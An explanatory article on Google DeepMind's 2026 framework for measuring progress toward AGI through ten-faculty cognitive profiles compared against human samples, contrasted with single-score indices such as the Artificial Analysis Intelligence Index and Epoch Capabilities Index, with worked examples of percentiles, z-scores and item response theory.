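# Cognitive profiles and single scores in Google DeepMind's 2026 framework for measuring progress toward AGI

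## The March 2026 paper and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can match the full range of human cognitive abilities. Companies and researchers often argue about how close AI is to AGI, but they have no agreed way to measure it. In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, proposed a method in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They divide general intelligence into ten broad abilities, called cognitive faculties, and suggest giving AI systems and a large sample of people the same tasks for each faculty. Each system would then have a cognitive profile of ten results, each showing where the system stands among the people tested.

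The only profiles in the paper are three samples for hypothetical systems. The authors did not think existing tests were good enough to profile a real one.

### Benchmarks, percentiles and z-scores

Most AI testing uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In its *New Report* of February 2026, the US standards agency NIST describes the usual benchmark result as the proportion of correct outputs across the benchmark's items. A system that answers 150 of 200 questions correctly therefore scores 75%. Strictly, that score describes only those 200 questions, and any estimate of how the system would do on other questions of the same kind has a wider margin of error.

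A score of 75% is also hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions are. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which nine countries and the European Union cooperate on AI testing, points out in *Best Practice* (2026) that evaluators need a baseline, such as human performance, to tell whether a score of 10% is strong or poor. A score of 10% would be impressive on research-level mathematics problems that defeat nearly every adult, but it would be a failure on a test of reading road signs. A human baseline is the set of scores that a sample of people get on the same tasks under the same conditions.

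An evaluator who has a baseline can restate the raw score in two ways. The first is as a percentile, which is the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms. If 1,000 adults take the 200-question test and the system, with a score of 75%, outperforms 930 of them, it is at the 93rd percentile.

The other is the z-score, the distance from the human average measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread. When scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. Suppose the adults average 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The system's z-score is then (75 − 60) / 10 = 1.5. On a bell curve, a z-score of 1.5 corresponds to the 93rd percentile, so the two measures agree here.

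If the same system also scores 75% on a second, easier test, where adults average 85% with a standard deviation of 5 points, its z-score there is −2 and it outperforms only about 2% of people. The same benchmark score therefore gives it nearly opposite standings on the two tests. Burnell and colleagues use percentiles to explain how to place a system among people, but their sample charts plot standardized scores.

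### Who wrote the paper, and why

The paper has thirteen authors. The first, Ryan Burnell, is a staff research scientist in the team that evaluates Gemini, Google's family of AI models, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a University of Cambridge notice for a talk on the paper. The last is Shane Legg, who in 2001 suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" as the title of a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. Legg did not know that Mark Gubrud had already used the term in a 1997 paper.

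Gubrud used the term for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could take over wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Goertzel's book emphasized self-understanding, self-control and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was built. Since then, Burnell and colleagues note, people have often used the term as shorthand for highly capable AI of various kinds.

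The paper is dated 16 March 2026. Google announced it the next day in a blog post, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026). The post gives the paper's subtitle as "A Cognitive Taxonomy", but the paper's title page has "A Cognitive Framework". Burnell and Kelly also opened a contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, to get missing tests built. The paper appeared on arXiv, a public server for research papers, in May.

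The authors want to provide a clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI, which they see as missing. Without one, they argue, people both underestimate and overhype current AI tools, and policymakers have little basis for writing rules. An earlier Google DeepMind paper, *Levels of AGI*, set out stages on the way to general intelligence but did not explain how to find out how far a given system is from human abilities. The 2026 paper addresses that problem by first listing the abilities that matter and then describing a procedure for testing AI systems against people on those abilities.

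The March 2026 paper calls its framework a starting point. Six months later, the AGI Society examined new announcements that AGI had arrived and reported in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that there was still no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

### What the authors object to

Burnell and colleagues cite two examples of earlier attempts to measure progress toward AGI, one by François Chollet from 2019 and one by Dan Hendrycks and others from 2025. They argue that existing efforts miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

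According to the paper, good benchmarks exist for problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world, but there are large gaps in metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks are fully public, so a system may have seen the questions or their solutions during training. In that case, a high score is weak evidence of its general ability.

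A single score, meaning one number that sums up a system's ability, could meet every objection above if someone tested all ten faculties on private questions, compared the results with a proper human sample, and averaged them. The contrast between profile and single score comes from the paper's method, which reports ten results and has no step for merging them.

Commentators drew the contrast more sharply. The technology site Geeky Gadgets wrote that the method "moves beyond simplistic, single-score evaluations" and gives a richer and more accurate picture. *Gubernaut* (2026), a paper about a control layer for AI agents, says the DeepMind authors aimed to expose the kind of profile that a "monolithic benchmark obscures". A profile could do that, but the claim overstates the reasons the authors gave. Profiles also still include summary scores, since each faculty gets an overall score for performance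 on many tasks.

José Hernández-Orallo, a researcher whom the DeepMind authors thank for feedback, made a related complaint to Science News in *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025). He said that many developers publish only one accuracy value per benchmark, without showing which kinds of question a model got right and wrong. A cognitive profile would only partly address this complaint. It separates abilities such as memory and reasoning, but a reader who sees a low result for memory would still need the results on individual tasks to learn what the system forgot.

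### The ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues take their list of faculties from research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are basic and two are composite, which means they draw on several others at once. The last column of the table gives a few of the narrower abilities that the paper's appendix lists under each faculty.

| Faculty | Kind | In short | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
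| Perception | basic | taking in and processing sensory information | recognizing objects, understanding speech |
| Generation | basic | producing text, speech, movements or computer actions | writing code, using tools |
| Attention | basic | focusing on what matters | ignoring distractions, noticing sudden changes |
| Learning | basic | acquiring new knowledge and skills | forming concepts, learning by watching others |
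| Memory | basic | storing and retrieving information over time | world knowledge, recall of events, forgetting what is outdated |
| Reasoning | basic | drawing valid conclusions | deduction, analogy |
| Metacognition | basic | knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own cognitive processes | judging one's confidence, noticing errors |
| Executive functions | basic | steering behavior toward goals | planning, suppressing a habitual response |
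| Problem solving | composite | finding effective solutions in a particular domain | mathematical problems, scientific discovery |
| Social cognition | composite | interpreting social information and responding appropriately | working out what others believe, negotiation |

The framework includes composite faculties because a system can have the individual faculties and still fail to combine them. In the paper, solving a problem means understanding it, retrieving relevant knowledge, breaking it into sub-goals, planning a sequence of actions and carrying out the plan. These steps draw on perception, memory, executive functions, reasoning and generation. The ten results in a profile therefore won't be independent of each other, since a system that plans badly should also score lower on problem solving.

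The authors acknowledge that the boundaries are loose even among the basic eight. Working memory, the ability to manipulate information internally (as in mental arithmetic), sits under executive functions despite its name, because it coordinates memory, attention and sometimes reasoning. A system's knowledge of its own abilities counts as metacognition, though the authors concede that it could be considered a special case of world knowledge, which they put under memory. Learning and memory are especially hard to test separately, so the authors distinguish them by how a system fails. A system that can recall stored facts but cannot update them has a learning failure, while one that learned something and later lost it has a memory failure.

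The authors hypothesize that the ten faculties cover the key abilities a highly general and highly capable system needs, and that a system with a significant weakness in any of them will probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. Their reasons are theoretical. For instance, a system that cannot plan would likely struggle with long, multi-step tasks. They offer no data linking results on the faculties to performance in real work, and they identify this as future research.

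### What a system can do, not how it does it

The taxonomy describes what a system can do and leaves open how it does it, so the same tests can be used on people and on AI systems built in very different ways. Burnell and colleagues cite David Marr's 1982 book on vision for this distinction between what a system does and how.

Memory is one example. Psychologists usually divide human memory into mechanisms such as short-term and long-term memory. An AI system may have nothing that corresponds to either, so the authors ask only how much information it can keep track of, for how long and how accurately. Reading also differs, because people take in text through their eyes or fingertips, while language models receive it directly as units called tokens. The authors still include reading, and say that an AGI should understand a given text at least as well as a person could by reading it.

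They don't follow the rule everywhere. They say that automatic pattern matching would not typically count as reasoning, which is a condition on how a system reaches its answer. A test that scores only answers cannot distinguish a system that reasons its way to correct conclusions from one that reaches the same conclusions by pattern matching. In the appendix, they also list generating internal thoughts as an ability, though they grant that it may be difficult or impossible to evaluate. Where they do follow the rule, it limits what a result can mean. A high standing on metacognition would show, for example, that a system estimates its own chances of being right as well as most people do, but not whether anything like human self-awareness lies behind the performance.

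### What the taxonomy leaves out

The list is based on human cognition, so abilities that people lack do not fit naturally on it. The authors mention perception by LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, and the direct generation of images. This first version also does not cover touch, smell or the sense of temperature in detail, because their importance for intelligent behavior remains unclear.

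Burnell and colleagues also discuss four broader matters outside the ten faculties that they think evaluators should consider. One is response speed. A system that fixes a software bug in a minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. Speed depends partly on how a system thinks, but also on hardware and network connections, so the authors would measure it across all the faculties instead of making it an eleventh.

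The framework does not list creativity as a separate ability because researchers disagree about how to define it and judging the quality of a truly new product is highly subjective. Creativity may also simply be a general feature of intelligent behavior. The framework does include some of its components, such as cognitive flexibility (under executive functions) and world knowledge.

Propensities are what a system tends to do rather than what it can do, such as how willing it is to take risks or how well it is aligned with human values. The authors consider them critical for safety but beyond the scope of the paper. The abilities under social cognition include deception and persuasion, which the authors say could be considered harmful depending on the context. A high standing on social cognition could therefore partly reflect skill at misleading people, and the profile would not show whether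 the system is inclined to use that skill.

The fourth matter is end-to-end testing, in which evaluators try a system on the actual work someone wants it to do. The authors consider this essential before any deployment and a complement to cognitive tests. They think cognitive tests can help explain why a system failed at a job and what its developers should improve, while end-to-end tests inform the decision to deploy it and predictions of its economic effects.

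## How a cognitive profile is built

Burnell and colleagues propose building a profile in three stages. Evaluators first test the AI system on a broad set of tasks covering all ten faculties. They then give the same tasks to a large sample of people. Finally, they work out where the system stands among those people on each faculty.

### Choosing the tasks

Google DeepMind proposes testing each faculty with tasks that isolate it, so that evaluators can tell what caused a poor result. A memory test with long, convoluted instructions, for instance, would partly measure reading comprehension. The tasks should also be held out, meaning evaluators keep the questions private. An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. Otherwise, a company like Google could both write and grade the tests for its own models.

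The tasks should range from those easy for people but hard for AI systems to those that test the limits of human ability. They should also vary in format, from multiple choice to open answers and from single questions to multi-step problems, because the format itself can raise or lower a score.

Burnell and Kelly announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests. It covered the four faculties where the paper found large gaps, plus executive functions.

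Isolating faculties with existing questions is difficult. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, profiled six AI systems using about 19,500 questions from 22 benchmarks. They had two language models rate how much each question demanded of 18 capabilities. The models' ratings hardly agreed on attention, which is one of DeepMind's ten faculties, or on remembering to carry out a planned action later, so the researchers dropped both. Many of the other 16 capabilities were hard to tell apart because they came up in the same questions, so the researchers merged them into eight.

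### Choosing the people

The proposed human sample is a demographically representative group of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a US high-school diploma. Burnell and colleagues consider it critical to sample widely because they want to capture the full range of human ability. They limit the sample to adults with this level of education because they also want to know how well systems will do in real-world situations, which require knowledge and abilities that people usually develop fully only as adults and sharpen through formal education. The paper does not give a sample size or name a country.

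In DeepMind's earlier framework, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) instead compared systems with adults who already have the relevant skill. They would judge a system's English writing, for example, only against people who are literate and fluent in English. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists the thresholds as the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a top level at which a system outperforms all humans.

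The choice of comparison group matters most for specialized skills, such as writing code, which the paper's appendix puts under generation, and medical and legal knowledge, which it puts under memory. Suppose that 5% of a general adult sample can program, and that a system writes better code than a fifth of those programmers. It would be at the 20th percentile among programmers but at the 96th percentile in the general sample, because it would also outperform the 95% who can't program.

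### Giving people the same test

People and AI systems should work under the same conditions, with the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and access to tools.

In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much testing conditions affect people's accuracy in answering questions about images. Their 153 participants saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and saw the question either only afterwards or both before and after. Among online participants, average accuracy was 67% with the brief view and the question only afterwards, and 81% with unlimited time and the question shown beforehand as well. On one of the ten benchmarks, the gap between conditions was 24 percentage points.

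The researchers also tested 20 AI models on the same questions. Thirteen outscored the people who had only glimpsed the images, but just six outscored those who had read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Either group could serve as a "human baseline", so readers need to know the test conditions to understand what it means for a model to beat one.

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, developers should report how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how much time they had, and any important differences from the test given to the AI.

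Tools are harder to match. Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how a system works inside and because people will use it with those tools. But if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. The researchers have no general solution and say that each test needs separate consideration. They think the human participants should at least have the same tools. That would make the comparison fairer, but the test would still not measure memory.

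### From test scores to a profile

To illustrate the calculation, suppose 1,000 adults and one AI system take a test of problem solving and a test of metacognition, each scored out of 100.

| Faculty | Human average | Human standard deviation | System's score | z-score | Percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem solving | 60 | 10 | 85 | 2.5 | about 99th |
| Metacognition | 70 | 8 | 62 | −1 | about 16th |

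For problem solving, the z-score is (85 − 60) / 10 = 2.5. If human scores follow a bell curve, about six of the 1,000 people do better than the system. For metacognition, the z-score is (62 − 70) / 8 = −1, and about 840 people do better. With real data, evaluators could count the people who scored lower than the system, which works for any distribution. They would do the same for the other eight faculties and show all ten results side by side.

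### One score for each faculty

Each person and each system needs an overall score on every faculty, but the paper leaves open how to calculate it. The simplest method, according to the paper, is to combine the results of all the tasks within a faculty.

Suppose the invented system's 62 for metacognition is the average of three tests, one for each part of metacognition in the paper's appendix. It scored 80 on knowledge of its own abilities, 76 on monitoring its own thinking and 30 on controlling it, while people average 70 on each. The system is better than the average person at noticing its mistakes but much worse at changing its approach in response. Another system that scored 62 on all three tests would get the same metacognition score in the profile.

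The average also depends on how many tests of each kind the evaluators include. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* that a simple average treats every task as equally important. If the evaluators had used four tests of monitoring instead of one, and the system had scored 76 on each, its metacognition average would have been 69. That is almost the human average, though the system's abilities would have been the same.

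A real model has shown a similar pattern. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave six AI models parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used intelligence test. (Isaac Galatzer-Levy is also an author of the March paper.) Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, scored at the 82nd percentile on the test's verbal comprehension index. It scored at only the 9th percentile on the vocabulary part, but above the 99.9th on two other parts, which raised the index.

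In VentureBeat's *Rethinking AI benchmarks*, Burnell said that ChatGPT's 90th-percentile result on the bar exam was not enough to decide whether to trust it in legal work, since the developer had not reported which questions it got wrong. In their 2023 article, Burnell, Schellaert and others recommended publishing breakdowns of the results as well as the result for every question. Evaluators could do the same for each faculty in a profile, so that readers could see the score of 30 included in the 62.

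### Item response theory

Burnell and colleagues suggest that a more sophisticated method, such as item response theory, could give more robust and informative faculty scores. Item response theory is a statistical model that estimates test-takers' ability and the difficulty of questions together.

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, explain how to apply it to AI. In a common version of the model, the probability that a test-taker with ability θ answers a question correctly is

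P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the difficulty of the question, a is how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test-takers, and c is the chance of getting it right by guessing. For a multiple-choice question with four options, c is 0.25. If b is 1 and a is 1.5, a test-taker with an ability of 1 has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 86% with an ability of 2 and 39% with an ability of 0.

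Evaluators usually know neither the test-takers' abilities nor the questions' difficulties at the start, so software alternates between estimating the two. It begins with rough guesses of ability, such as the number of questions each test-taker got right, and uses them to estimate the properties of the questions. It then uses those properties to improve the ability estimates, and repeats both steps until the model fits the data well enough.

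Unlike a plain average, this method gives little weight to questions that strong and weak test-takers answer equally well. It also lets test-takers answer different questions, as long as the questions are on a common scale. That would help with the human sample, because a person can't answer thousands of questions as an AI system can.

Estimates of question difficulty depend on who takes the test. If evaluators tested only AI systems, they would learn only which questions are difficult for AI systems. To compare a system with people, they would have to test people too. But the standard model gives each question one difficulty for everyone, so evaluators who use it assume that questions people find harder are also harder for AI systems.

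That assumption is doubtful. Burnell and colleagues ask for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and the reverse also occurs. In an example from Kang and colleagues, 13 of 14 models built on language models answered a question about an image correctly, but no more than two people out of five did so under any viewing condition. Evaluators could drop such questions, but they would lose some of the differences between people and AI systems that a profile is meant to show. If they kept them, they would need a model that allows a question to have one difficulty for people and another for AI.

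Prunty and colleagues instead set the difficulty of each question from ratings of what it demands, so they can profile a single system without comparing it with other test-takers. Each capability gets a level on an open-ended scale, with a range of uncertainty that widens when the questions provide little evidence. These levels are not percentiles, and the researchers don't claim that a given level corresponds to any fixed share of people. They would have to test people too to get the kind of profile DeepMind proposes.

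The researchers also had to decide how to treat questions that demand several capabilities at once. If a system is two units above what a question demands on one capability and two units below on another, and strengths make up for weaknesses, it has a 50% chance of success (ignoring any adjustment for how easy the questions are overall). If the weakest capability decides the outcome, the chance is only 12%. The researchers' model has a setting that moves between these extremes, and they chose its value by checking how well the model recovered the known capabilities of simulated systems. Averaging the tasks within a faculty always lets a high score on one task make up for a low score on another, without any such check.

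### What percentiles leave out

A percentile stops rising once a system has outperformed everyone in the sample, so a system that scores one point more than the best person gets the same percentile as a system that scores double that person's score.

Percentiles are also imprecise near the top. In a sample of 1,000, the top percentile consists of ten people. If a system outperforms exactly 99% of the population, the number of people in the sample who beat it could easily range from 4 to 16 by chance.

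Larger human samples help, but DeepMind's method also requires them to be demographically representative. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares language models with 603,322 people who answered a 50-question personality questionnaire, so the top percentile contains about 6,000 people. The researchers selected records by checking for valid answers and a single submission from each internet address, but did not try to make the sample demographically representative.

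Z-scores can show differences that percentiles hide. *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (2026) compares AI models with norms for children. In one setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 5.33 standard deviations above average in working memory and 2 below average in fluid and visual reasoning. On a bell curve, only about one person in 20 million would score as high as 5.33, so no realistic sample could confirm that figure. The model also got full marks on both working-memory tests, so they could not have measured any higher ability.

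Galatzer-Levy and colleagues had the same problem with adult norms. Three of their six models got the top score of 150 for working memory, so they wrote harder tests, including number sequences with up to 1,600 items where the original test stops at nine. Newer models soon got full marks on the harder working-memory tests too. The researchers had also scaled the new tests against AI models' performance instead of people's, so the results no longer showed how a model ranks among humans.

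The ceiling matters little for judging whether a system can match people at reasoning, since it is enough to know that the system outperforms all of them. It is a bigger problem for tracking further progress or comparing two systems that are both beyond the human range.

Percentiles also don't show whether a system does a task well. A classification of AI tests published by the OECD distinguishes absolute results, which measure performance against a fixed criterion, from relative results, which measure it against a reference such as human performance. Percentiles are relative, so if most people are badly overconfident, a system could be at the 80th percentile for judging its own confidence and still be overconfident. Someone deciding when to rely on its answers would need to know how often its high-confidence answers are right.

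### Three example patterns

Burnell and colleagues describe three patterns that a profile might have:

- The system is below the human median on at least one faculty. The median is the middle score, which half the sample falls below. The authors say that such a system has significant cognitive weaknesses and is likely to struggle in at least some real-world situations.
- The system is above the median on all ten faculties. They expect it to do well in many real-world situations.
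- The system is at the 99th percentile on all ten. They say it can match almost anyone in the sample across all the faculties, but they want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions, because no practical sample captures the full scope of human ability.

The hypothetical system above fits the first pattern because it scores at the 16th percentile on metacognition, and it would fit that pattern however well it solved problems.

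According to the framework, a system with the second pattern matches the abilities of at least 50% of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but it doesn't mean that the system outperforms half the people on all ten. A system just above the median on every faculty outperforms a person on all of them only if that person is at or below the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, about one person in 1,000 would meet that condition. People who do well on one faculty tend to do well on others, so the real share would be higher, but still well below half.

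The claim about the third pattern is better supported. At most 1% of the sample can beat such a system on any given faculty, so at most 10% can beat it on at least one of the ten. The other 90% or more do no better than the system on any faculty.

The paper is inconsistent about this last pattern. The text refers to the third hypothetical chart as an example of a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty, but according to the caption, that system outperforms the best human score in the sample on every faculty. In a sample of 1,000, up to ten people could beat a system at the 99th percentile on a given faculty, but nobody could beat a system that outperforms the best human score.

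According to a footnote, the maximum is a somewhat stronger test, but its uncertainty is difficult to quantify. The maximum also depends on sample size. With the invented problem-solving scores, the best of 100 people would typically get about 85, the best of 1,000 about 92 and the best of 10,000 about 99. The invented system's score of 85 could therefore match the best human in a small study and fall well short in a large one. The score needed for the 99th percentile would stay at about 83 at all three sample sizes.

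### How uncertain the results are

Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to quantify the uncertainty in every faculty score so that readers can tell whether a difference between two systems, or between a system and people, is meaningful. They name three main sources of uncertainty.

Because of randomness, an AI system can give very different answers when it attempts the same task again, especially if the task has many steps. Suppose that repeated runs move each of the invented system's scores up or down by as much as 4 points. Its metacognition score would range from 58 to 66, or from the 7th to the 31st percentile. Its problem-solving score would range from 81 to 89, but its percentile would only move from the 98th to just under the 100th. On a chart of percentiles, the system would look erratic at metacognition and steady at problem solving. In z-scores, the ranges are much closer in size,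 at 1 standard deviation for metacognition and 0.8 for problem solving.

Task quality is another source of uncertainty. A badly worded prompt can make a capable system fail, and tasks that are all alike test only part of a faculty. Evaluators can reduce this uncertainty by writing better and more varied tasks, and they can average out randomness by running each task several times.

The third source is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. If a test of attention depends mostly on reading comprehension, or if its questions have leaked into a system's training data, the score may not reflect the system's attention. Repeating the test would make the score more precise but would not correct this problem.

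## How single scores are built and what they leave out

A single score for an AI model can be its accuracy on one benchmark, a weighted average of its results on several, or a statistical model's estimate of its ability based on many results. None of these requires a sample of people, so all are easier to produce than a cognitive profile.

### Accuracy on one benchmark

For years, AI companies reported the percentage of questions their models answered correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above the 25% that random guessing would give. GPT-3, the best model when MMLU came out in 2020, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. Companies have since stopped reporting the score. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get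 much above 93% without cheating.

The score rose by 42.5 points between GPT-3 and GPT-4 but by only 3.8 between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. GPT-4's score left little room for improvement on the test, so the slowdown is weak evidence that AI was improving more slowly. Researchers can follow progress for longer by combining results from several benchmarks.

### A weighted average: the Intelligence Index

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company, which tests AI models independently, combines nine benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1, in use since November 2026, has these components:

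| Category (25% each) | Benchmark | What models do | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | complete tasks in long business projects | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | run workflows across business apps | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | change the code of open-source projects | 15% |
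| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | carry out tasks at a command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | carry out scientific tasks at a command line | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | solve physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | recall facts (10%) without making them up (5%) | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | answer 1,000 questions on reasoning and knowledge | 10% |

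Most of these results are percentages, but AA-Briefcase gives an Elo rating, which rises when a model's work wins comparisons with other models' work. To put the rating on the same scale, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A model with a rating of 1,500 gets 0.5, and because AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, this adds 7.5 points to the model's index.

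Sebastian Raschka's gallery of AI models lists four category scores for Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral: 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions. Their average is 26.05, and the model's official index is 26.0. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same index, although it would score twice as high in science and much lower in knowledge work.

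Artificial Analysis also changed the index's set of benchmarks five times between January and October 2026. The October revision dropped four tests and added three, so scores from before and after it are not comparable. In August, the software developer Simon Willison called Qwen 3.8 27B "truly astonishing" because this small model scored 52, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. That comparison was valid in that both models were scored on the same version. The 52 cannot be compared with Mistral Large 4's 26.0, which comes from a different version.

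### An estimated ability: the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by estimating how hard each benchmark is. Epoch AI, a research organization, uses scores from 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the index, and members of its AGI safety team helped write it, but Epoch runs the index independently.

ECI uses a form of item response theory in which a whole benchmark takes the place of a single question. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

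expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI). D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the slope, which sets how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

Two benchmarks can have the same difficulty, such as 145.4, but different slopes, such as 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty, so it should score 1 / (1 + e^(−0.08 × 4.6)), or 59%, on the first benchmark and 72% on the second. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% and 24%. The steeper benchmark separates these two models better, but models far above its difficulty all score close to 100% on it, and models far below all score close to 0%.

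Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together with a Bayesian method, which finds the range of values that fit the observed scores. The published ECI is the average of that range, and a 90% interval shows the uncertainty. Models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if results from other models link those benchmarks. For example, if one model was tested only on an old, easy benchmark and another only on a new, hard one, a third model tested on both helps show how much harder the new one is. Each model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes provide little information.

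The scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A 10-point gain should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale, but a single ECI score has no meaning on its own and does not show how a model compares with people. When the index began, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, the organization METR's estimate of how long a task AI agents can complete.

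In its *Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 17 November, Epoch reported that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was roughly level with Fable 5.2.

Small gaps between leading models' scores mean little. In Epoch AI's data, the earlier Claude Fable 5 has an ECI of 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 161.7 is well within that interval. A model's score can also change without new results for that model, because each update re-estimates every score. Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0 in one Epoch AI table and 153.1 in another.

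### The case against one number

The most familiar complaint about averages is that strengths offset weaknesses. In their 2023 *Science* article, Burnell and colleagues give the example of a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The 90% figure was correct, but it was a poor guide to how accurately the system would classify a darker-skinned woman.

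Evaluators can build a single score so that strong results don't hide weak ones. On AutomationBench-AA, Artificial Analysis gives a model zero for a task if it breaks something it was supposed to leave alone, however much of the task it completed. FrontierCode gives zero for failing any of certain essential checks. Evaluators could apply the same kind of rule to a whole index, so the complaint that single scores hide weaknesses is about averaging. Cognitive profiles have the same problem if evaluators average the tests within each faculty, although a strong result in reasoning still can't hide a weak one in memory.

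A single score also depends on the weights chosen for its parts. Burnell and colleagues point to BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, whose overall score counts a sports task as much as a causal reasoning task. Changing the weights can change a score substantially. Mistral Large 4 would score about 22 on the Intelligence Index if science made up half of it and the other three categories shared the rest equally, and about 31 if knowledge work made up half instead. Artificial Analysis itself uses different weights for different professions, according to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*. Its index for finance and accounting gives 30% to agentic knowledge work (tasks such as building spreadsheets) and 25% to business knowledge.

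ECI partly answers this objection because a statistical model sets its weights, based on which benchmarks carry the most information. But Epoch AI still chooses the benchmarks, looking for ones that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. If many of them were coding tests, coding ability would count for a lot in the score. In *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI said it planned to let users who disagreed with its selection pick their own.

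The choice of benchmarks may matter less for rankings than for measurements of change. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated the quality of AI models from benchmark scores and used it to track how fast prices fell for a given level of quality. When he dropped the benchmarks suspected of contamination, whose questions models may have seen in training, the ranking of the models hardly changed (0.998, where 1 would mean identical). But the estimated fall in prices, originally 0.73 log points a year (about 52%), shifted by 0.49 log points. An index can therefore rank models correctly and still measure the distances between them poorly.

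A single score leaves out abilities that its component tests don't measure. The Intelligence Index is mostly text-based and in English, and Artificial Analysis tests visual reasoning, speech and other languages separately. None of the index's nine components tests social cognition, so a model could become much better at working out what other people believe and its score might not change. Epoch AI likewise warns that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field.

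Defenders of single scores can reply that abilities tend to rise together, so results on tested abilities tell us something about untested ones. How much they tell us depends on how strongly benchmarks correlate. A profile also leaves things out, but readers can more easily see when a planned part is missing. If evaluators had no good test of attention, a profile would show nine results and a gap, while an average of the nine would look complete.

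Finally, readers of a single score can't see which items a model failed. Burnell and colleagues describe an AI system that was better overall at breast cancer screening than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found. Another system, which sorted images into categories such as ships and horses, relied on backgrounds and watermarks. In both cases, researchers found the problem only by looking at individual errors. Outsiders can rarely do that. Burnell and colleagues cite an analysis that found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results.

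This is mainly an argument for publishing more detail, and the organizations behind the indices already publish some of it. Artificial Analysis reports results by category. Epoch uses a model's ECI to predict its score on each benchmark, and publishes separate ECI values for mathematics and software engineering. A model with a general ECI of 155 might have a mathematics ECI of 160, which would show that it was unusually strong in mathematics. Neither organization's breakdown shows which questions a model got wrong.

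In their 2023 article, Burnell and colleagues accept that aggregate scores allow simple comparisons "at a glance" and say that breakdowns can appear "instead of, or alongside" them. They also ask for benchmarks that test specific capabilities, which is close to what the DeepMind paper proposed three years later. According to the University of Leeds' *More transparency needed about merits of AI*, co-author Anthony Cohn tied the need for better reporting to "often exaggerated" claims about progress toward AGI.

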